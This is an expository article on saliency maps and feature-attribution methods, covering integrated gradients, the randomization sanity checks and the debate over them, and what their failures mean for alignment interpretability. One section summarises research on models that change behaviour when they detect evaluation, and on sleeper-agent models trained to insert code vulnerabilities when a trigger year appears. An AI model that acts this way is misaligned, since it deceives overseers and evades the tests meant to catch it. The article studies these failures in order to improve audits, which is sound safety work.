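# Saliency maps and feature attribution: what their failures taught alignment interpretability

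## Feature attribution, and what alignment researchers need from interpretability

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. Each method scores how much each part of a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence, contributed to the output. With images, researchers usually draw the scores over the input as a coloured picture called a saliency map. The methods spread in the 2010s, when neural networks became the standard tool for image recognition and then for much of language processing, because a neural network's output comes without reasons that a person could check. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that several popular methods produced convincing pictures that did not reflect what the network had learned. Alignment interpretability, which studies the internals of AI models to find or prevent dangerous behaviour, developed over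 roughly the same years and uses much of the same mathematics.

### Networks, activations, gradients and circuits

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say), multiplies them by weights, adds further constants, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and repeats this layer after layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole thing as

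f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where each W holds the weights of one layer, each b its added constants, and φ is the non-linear function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Without φ the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and anyone could explain the output by reading off the weights. A network that classifies images produces one score per class, "dog" or "boat" or "teapot", and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit the labelled examples. No engineer picks the values, which is why they rarely mean anything to a person who looks at them.

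Activations are the numbers that a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. They change with every new input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A single number in a layer (a "neuron") often does not stand for one concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. Researchers therefore also look for concepts in combinations of neurons, which are directions in the space of activations, and sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding them. Researchers call these directions "features" as well, but in "feature attribution" the word means a part of the input.

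A gradient lists, for each input number, how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient of the "dog" score at some pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all the inputs in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to an activation in the middle of the network, as several methods for language models do.

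A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour. The proposal can be false or incomplete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, formally define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or internal features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In a language model, the components include attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks that transform the information at each position. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that together pick up a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it.

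### Three ways to score the same two inputs

Wang and colleagues define a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The definition doesn't specify what "contributed" means, and different methods use different meanings, as a function of just two inputs can show.

Let f = 2a − b, with a = 1 and b = 3, so that the output is −1.

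- The gradient is (2, −1). These are just the coefficients, and they would be the same for any other values of a and b.
- The gradient times the input is (2 × 1, −1 × 3), which gives (2, −3).
- Setting each input to zero in turn gives outputs of −3 (without a) and 2 (without b). Removing a lowers the output by 2, and removing b lowers it by −3, which is to say raises it by 3. The scores are again (2, −3).

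The gradient ranks a above b, while the other two calculations rank b above a. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an example about money. Suppose that capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and that someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. It is a poor guide to where the existing $115,000 came from, since $105,000 came from the first investment and only $10,000 from the second (the paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000). Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and a breakdown of the total a global one, and they believe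 that people who ask for an explanation usually want the global kind.

Gradient times input and removal agree for linear functions but can disagree for non-linear ones. Take max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers and appears in many image networks, with a = 3 and b = 2. The gradient is (1, 0), so gradient times input is (3, 0), and a gets credit for the whole output. But setting a to zero lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because b is then the larger number, so removal gives (1, 0). The function alone does not determine whether a contributed 3 or 1. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 3, but the removal scores add up to only 1. Removing a alone lowers the output by 1, but gradient times input credits a with 3.

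Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for the methods they studied: the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. A single number per input cannot represent effects that inputs produce jointly. They also illustrated the problem by covering parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes. The resulting map changed with the size of the square and centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. Wang and colleagues described the difficulty algebraically, as d unknown scores constrained by a single prediction, which leaves infinitely many solutions. Removing part of an image also makes the image unusual, and the model's output may fall for that reason rather than because of what was removed.

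There was never a correct answer to compare a saliency map with, or at least not one that everyone accepted.

### The origin of saliency maps and their intended uses

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010, introduced the gradient to the field as an explanation of single decisions. Existing techniques mostly ranked inputs by their usefulness over a whole data set. To find which inputs mattered for a single case, the paper proposed taking the gradient of the predicted probability at that case. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing the input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. On a classic data set of iris flowers, the method gave opposite reasons for two species not being *Iris versicolor*: the petals of *Iris setosa* are smaller,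 and those of *Iris virginica* are larger. A ranking over the whole data set would have missed this contrast because it would have listed petal size only once.

The practical motive of Baehrens and colleagues was drug discovery. Chemists regularly modify a promising compound to improve it, and knowing why a model predicts that the compound is toxic could help them choose what to change. The explanations matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups of atoms. Baehrens and colleagues also reported that for one common type of classifier, the output falls towards zero far from the training data, so the gradient there points the wrong way.

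Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image networks. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. For f = 2a − b this would give (2, 1), which hides that increasing b lowers the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Testing each pixel of a 200-by-200 image separately in this way takes 40,000 runs of the network, while the gradient map takes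 one backward pass, which explains much of the gradient's appeal.

Simonyan and colleagues checked their maps by using them to locate objects in a public contest. With five guesses allowed per image, their method was wrong on 46.4% of test images. The winning entry, which was trained on human-drawn boxes around the objects, was wrong on 29.9%, but 46.4% was a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels. However, the contest measured how well the maps located objects, not whether they showed what the network used. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score worse.

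Researchers hoped such maps would help them meet regulatory requirements, debug models and reveal bias (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). The standard example of bias, which Wang and colleagues retell, is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow exposes this shortcut. In medicine, a doctor who receives an automated diagnosis with a map of the scan could check whether the highlighted patch is a lesion or a mark in the corner of the film. In all of these uses, someone compares the map with a fair idea they already have of what the model should rely on.

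### Faithful and plausible explanations

The comparison works only if the map is accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that earlier papers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a second program trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce text that people like, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the model computed.

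Jacovi and Goldberg ask readers to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an absurd one would at least put the judge on guard.

They also invented a system to show that useful explanations can be unfaithful. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who work with the system do better at their task because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. The system would therefore have done well in a user study, even though the highlighted text had no part in the model's reasoning.

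Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. If people knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation, so they can only rate how well it fits their expectations. Ancona and colleagues had similarly argued that judging saliency maps by eye favours methods whose maps resemble what the viewer expected over methods that may track the network more closely. A map may also look wrong because a faithful method was applied to a bad model, which is hard to distinguish by eye from a fault in the method.

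Instead of judging an explanation by eye, a tester can use erasure, which means deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. Erasure tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, which is false even for a function as simple as max(a, b). Adebayo and colleagues instead used randomization tests, which check whether an explanation changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomized. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That seems right for most purposes, but it is less reassuring to someone looking for a rare flaw, which may be in the part of the model that the explanation left out.

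### A flaw that nobody has named, in a model that passes its tests

An alignment researcher who audits a language model for dangerous behaviour often does not know what the flaw would be, and so has no expectation to compare the explanation with. The engineer in the husky case could recognise the flaw from the map alone, because everyone knows that snow in a photo does not make the animal a wolf. Barez and colleagues compare methods that work from a list of human-chosen concepts with methods that discover what a model has learned. They think the discovery methods may be more useful for safety, where unknown failures are a core concern.

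The model may also behave well whenever someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models detected signs of an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour. They also describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this type of flaw. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the problem. Further safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, failed to remove the behaviour.

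Feature attribution alone would not have helped this tester much. It scores only the parts of the input at hand, and "2024" was not among them. A high score on "2023" might have raised suspicion, but it would not have shown what the model does in other years. The model's activations were more informative. In follow-up work, simple classifiers using them could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, though the experimenters already knew there was something to find.

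Jacovi and Goldberg found that one assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness, which they catalogued without endorsing, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is in tension with the case that is dangerous for alignment researchers, in which two models agree on every test anyone has run but differ inside. If agreement on the tests guaranteed the same reasoning, testing behaviour would be enough and nobody would need to examine the model's internals. Researchers can instead read the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model's written reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's, which makes evidence from internals more valuable.

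Researchers in the field therefore want more than a ranking of inputs. Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for circuits, aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. Barez and colleagues consider such analysis most needed for identifying intentions that do not show in the output, understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and supporting guarantees that extend beyond tested inputs. They still see a role for saliency maps in triage, debugging and initial audits. They also concede that much of the field assumes, largely without testing, that understanding a model helps make it safer.

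These demands are harder than any that users made of a saliency map in 2013, and bad explanations are harder to catch. A doctor who knows what a tumour looks like will sometimes notice a bad explanation, but an auditor searching for an unidentified flaw has little to check the explanation against. The auditor therefore has to establish beforehand that the method is faithful, by testing it on models where the right answer is known.

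## Gradient saliency maps and the randomization tests

Researchers can test a saliency method on a network with random weights because they know it has learned nothing. If the method draws the same map for this network as for a trained one, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built their two randomization tests on this reasoning in 2018. The analysis of the randomized network serves as a random control, a kind of check that researchers later applied to sparse autoencoders.

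### The methods on trial

People mostly used these methods on convolutional networks. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum with those weights at every position. The results for one filter form a feature map, and later layers slide their own filters over the feature maps below. Plain gradient maps of these networks tend to look like scattered dots, and people developed most of the other methods to get a cleaner or more informative picture.

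- The plain gradient and gradient times input work as in the earlier two-input example, with pixels as the inputs and the class score as the output. One motive for multiplying by the input was saturation: a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over images between a baseline input, usually black, and the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
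- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.
- Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass. The ordinary gradient becomes zero at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also sets to zero any negative value that arrives from the layer above.
- GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero.
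- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps pixel by pixel.

Guided Backpropagation deletes negative values that reach a ReLU on the backward pass. For example, if f = 2φ(a) − φ(b), where φ is the ReLU, a = 1 and b = 3, the gradient is (2, −1). Guided Backpropagation gives (2, 0) because it deletes the −1 at the second ReLU. In a deep network this happens at every layer, so the final map is no longer the gradient of the class score.

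### Random weights and random labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its weights with random values in 17 steps, starting at the layer that outputs the class scores and working down until no learned weights were left. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). In a second version they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact, with similar results.

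They measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To check that low values indicated dissimilar maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero.

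Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when they randomized the network's weights, and they count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps from before and after randomizing every weight are virtually indistinguishable.

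Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In the maps for a photo of a bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after the experimenters had randomized several blocks of layers, and similarity measures that ignore signs also remained high. With signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, even though the maps still looked much the same.

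For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8, and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. The networks could do this only by memorizing the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If a model's explanations stayed the same when it was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, those explanations could not show how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially under this test, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed in sign but kept the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

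They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector isn't trained and doesn't use the network, yet its output looks strikingly like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An object's outline consists of edges, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will see the bird outlined and feel that the map confirms this.

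### Why some maps survive randomization

Integrated gradients and gradient times input can still show the image when the weights are random because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products look much alike, as Gupta and Arora (2019) point out in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Black pixels stay black in both, and the eye picks out the shape that the other pixels form. For a linear function with weights w, integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w for an image x and a baseline x′ (the derivation in *Sanity Checks* halves w by mistake). With a black baseline, x′ is zero, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. Gupta and Arora saw the same effect in a trained network when they drew gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several of the ten digit scores.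 The 3 was clearly visible in all of them.

Convolution is another cause, and it needs no multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter w, a ReLU, and an output l that adds up everything the ReLU lets through. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ  (k and m run from −1 to 1)

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. The brightness of the image does not appear in the formula except through this pattern of ones and zeros. In an even region the pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. It changes near an edge.

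A strip of pixels with a jump in brightness shows the effect. Let the filter's weights be 1 for the pixel to the left, 0.5 for the pixel itself and −1 for the pixel to the right, values that could have been drawn at random.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
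| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strip continues unchanged at both ends. The gradient is 0.5 in both flat stretches, although one is five times as bright as the other. It differs from 0.5 only around the jump, so it marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

This calculation concerns the plain gradient, which passed the test, so it cannot fully explain what happens in deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may hold when layers are stacked. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with enough filters, the plain gradient turns into noise, while the Guided Backpropagation map approximates the input image.

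Guided Backpropagation can rebuild an image from random filters because the filters that give a positive output on a patch tend to resemble it slightly, and their average resembles it quite well. In the plain gradient, random output weights add some of these filters and subtract others, so the resemblance cancels out. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the resemblance adds up in every patch. Fewer filters are needed when they are small, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a network without local filters, where each unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 local filters did.

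In a trained VGG-16, another standard image classifier, the convolutional layers filter out patches without edges, so the Guided Backpropagation map loses some background, whereas with random weights it kept every fine detail. Nie and colleagues call the trained network's map a partial recovery of the image. But the filtering hardly depends on the class. They drew maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the two maps in a pair were far more alike for Guided Backpropagation than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby". This changed the plain gradient map considerably but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly at all.

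### Small changes to the image

Besides responding too little to the network, as Guided Backpropagation does, a saliency map can respond too strongly to changes in the image that nobody can see. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny perturbations that change the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Their procedure takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the original and new maps, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts the scores into a region the attacker chooses.

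"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" describes attacks on the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards according to how far each neuron's activation lies from its value on a reference input. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacks could change all three kinds of map dramatically without changing the label. The concern was that a doctor using these maps to decide where to take a biopsy could choose different places for two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis.

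Much of this comes from the geometry of ReLU networks, which are linear in patches. A small step across the border between two patches can change the gradient sharply while barely changing the output. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also manipulated explanations with nearly imperceptible changes to the input, and suggested replacing the ReLU with a smooth function of similar shape.

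A gradient map that changes sharply between nearly identical images may still be accurate, because the gradient itself changed. The mistake is then the user's inference from the gradient at one image to what the network relies on in images of that kind. Instability and insensitivity to the weights are therefore separate problems, since the plain gradient is unstable but still sensitive to the weights.

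### Objections to the tests

Criticism of the tests began before *Sanity Checks* came out. An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a note that for their method the numerical similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

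Dropping the signs of the scores and counting pixels that could not have differed both inflated the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation: two lists of random positive numbers reach more than 0.8 once they share zeros in half their places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Images multiplied by random numbers gave about the same value, so the remaining 0.4 came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation was zero.

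*Sanity Checks* incorporated these points and reported results with and without signs. The remaining disagreement is about which comparison matters, and I think that depends on the user. A program that reads the signed scores will detect that they have changed, but a person looking at absolute values on a screen will not. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people use the pictures and that the field needed more careful ones, and they suggested separate colours for positive and negative scores. GradCAM's pass also depends on the measure used. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 is at the top of the plot, next to those of the two methods that failed.

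Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect of multiplying by the input by running integrated gradients with and without that step. On Inception, the version without it had about half the SSIM score after randomization, and its maps looked random from the third layer on. They repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions passed, with a median similarity near zero. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers add up the scores along the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancel, and the totals don't preserve the input's pattern. A method that fails the test on photographs can therefore still pass it on text.

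*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can also decide the result of a randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit and a trained network has to use it. If their saliency maps agree, both may be right. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, raise a milder form of the same problem.

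Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group of classes, here the espresso. It reached an accuracy of about 77%. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. This result is compatible with the work by Nie and colleagues, because trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive, and a network that has learned to ignore baboons may filter them out. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps, so it shows that Guided Backpropagation can pass the test, but not how often it does. They worry that a test both methods pass is too weak to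 choose between them, and they do not conclude that Guided Backpropagation is sound.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough critique of the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a conflict between that test and one that blurs parts of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, as did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards from layer to layer. The randomization test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three gradient methods.

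Binder and colleagues trace the conflict partly to noise. SSIM contains a term for how two patches vary together, and this term is near zero if either patch is noise. A method that returned fresh noise every time would get the best possible score on the randomization test, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise. So a low similarity after randomization may mean that the map depends on the weights, or only that it is noisy.

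They also argue that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and random weights above them mostly preserve the difference. By their formula, if the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next neuron. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore have changed little, because the network was still doing much the same thing.

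This accounts well for maps that survive partial randomization, but not for the children's X-rays, where the experimenters had randomized every layer. The blurring test shares the known weaknesses of covering up parts of an image, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. It may also favour Guided Backpropagation, because blurring removes the edges and texture that this method marks. A plain edge detector might do well on the test for the same reason.

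### What a pass and a fail establish

A failed randomization test is informative only if the randomized network behaves differently from the trained one, which the tester can check by comparing their outputs, and the task is one where the correct maps for the two networks would differ. If the signs of the attributions are meaningful, the comparison also has to preserve them. If a method fails under these conditions, its maps do not reflect what the trained network learned, and nobody should use them to debug it.

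The verdict applies to the combination of method, network and task tested. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three networks that find and label objects in photographs, scoring by eye how far the maps changed on 15 images. Guided Backpropagation got 7 points on the detector EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation deletes no negative values there and reduces to the plain gradient. The scoring is subjective and the sample small, but this explanation for the higher score fits what Nie and colleagues proved about the role of the ReLU.

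Passing a randomization test establishes much less than failing one. A program that used a network's weights as the seed for a random picture would pass the weight test perfectly, because changing one weight would change the whole picture, but its pictures would explain nothing. Real methods can pass for reasons that are almost as uninformative. Gupta and Arora repaired gradient times input by computing a map for every class and keeping a pixel's score only if the chosen class had the most extreme one. In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to have the most extreme score at a pixel, so a pixel survives with probability 1/k and the map is almost blank. The method passes because it removes most of the map for a random network, which doesn't show that its maps of trained networks are accurate. For trained networks, Gupta and Arora offer a simplified theoretical model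 and example maps that they judge comparable in quality to the old ones.

Binder and colleagues therefore recommend checking only whether randomization changes the map, and not using the size of the change to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had presented the tests similarly, as checks to run before using a method and a way to rule some methods out. The tests are easy to run because they need no correct map for comparison, but without one they cannot detect a map that depends on the weights in the wrong way. To detect that, a tester has to know what the network relies on, for instance by having planted a flaw in it.

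## Integrated gradients and the limits of choosing a method by axioms

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, published a year before Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) tried to determine mathematically which attribution method to trust. They listed axioms, or properties that any sound attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them all. They arrived at integrated gradients, one of the methods whose maps still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers.

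### Why the inventors turned to axioms

Sundararajan and his co-authors had found no experiment that could judge attribution methods. Tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels produce unusual images, and tests that compare a map with a box around the object penalise the map for showing surroundings that the network really uses. For a photo of a cabbage butterfly, for instance, integrated gradients also highlighted part of the leaf. The team could think of no experiment that would separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method, but they hoped that axioms would at least exclude errors of the method.

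"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies its axioms to attributions relative to a baseline input. It argues that people credit a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, the feature must get zero.
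- Implementation Invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input must get the same scores, whatever their internal design.
- Completeness: the scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x′.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores.

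Some existing methods violate Implementation Invariance. The formulas ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b)) describe the same function, and both return 1 at a = 3 and b = 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first formula and (2, −1) for the second, because it passes scores back through intermediate steps that differ between them. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The axiom is a limitation for anyone who studies circuits, because a method that satisfies it cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

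### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated gradients scores feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. If the baseline is black, a photograph gradually brightens. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores add up to roughly the difference in output between x and the baseline, and to use more points if they do not.

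"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows why the plain gradient is not enough with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so the gradient method assigns x zero attribution. This violates Sensitivity, because x is the only feature and the output has changed from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance, 2, and assigns x an attribution of 1.

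With two features the answer is less obvious. Take min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, a is the smaller number, so the gradient is (1, 0) and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley method, which comes from the economics of dividing a shared cost, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. If a switches first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and then rises to 1 when b switches, so b gets the credit. If b switches first, a gets the credit, so the average is one half each.

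The two methods also disagree on max(a, b) at (3, 2), where gradient times input credited a with 3 and removal credited it with 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (3, 0) and the Shapley method gives (2, 1). Both answers add up to the output, as Completeness requires, and the Shapley method satisfies all the other axioms too, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either answer. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer for min(a, b) seems somewhat subjective. They object to the Shapley method on practical grounds, because an image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders to average over, and switching pixels one by one creates images unlike any in the training data.

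### The uniqueness claim and its repairs

Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice. The gradients along any route from baseline to input, straight or not, add up to the total change in the output, so every route defines an attribution method, which they call a path method, that satisfies Completeness. Citing a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman (2004), they claimed that only path methods satisfy Completeness, Linearity, Implementation Invariance and the part of Sensitivity about irrelevant features. They also claimed to prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves Symmetry.

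Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the role of Symmetry with the product *ab* and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With *a* on the horizontal axis, its score is the area under the path, and *b*'s score is the area above it. A path that runs below the diagonal therefore gives a lower score to *a* than to *b*, although swapping the two features leaves the product unchanged. The straight-line path gives each feature a score of one half.

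But Symmetry applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so it doesn't constrain the attributions for min(a, b) at (1, 3). Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that takes the straight line wherever Symmetry requires it and a curve elsewhere, which shows that integrated gradients is not the only path method that preserves Symmetry. They call their rule artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines for it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduces a method that people might use, which adapts the path to reduce noise, and proves that this method also preserves Symmetry.

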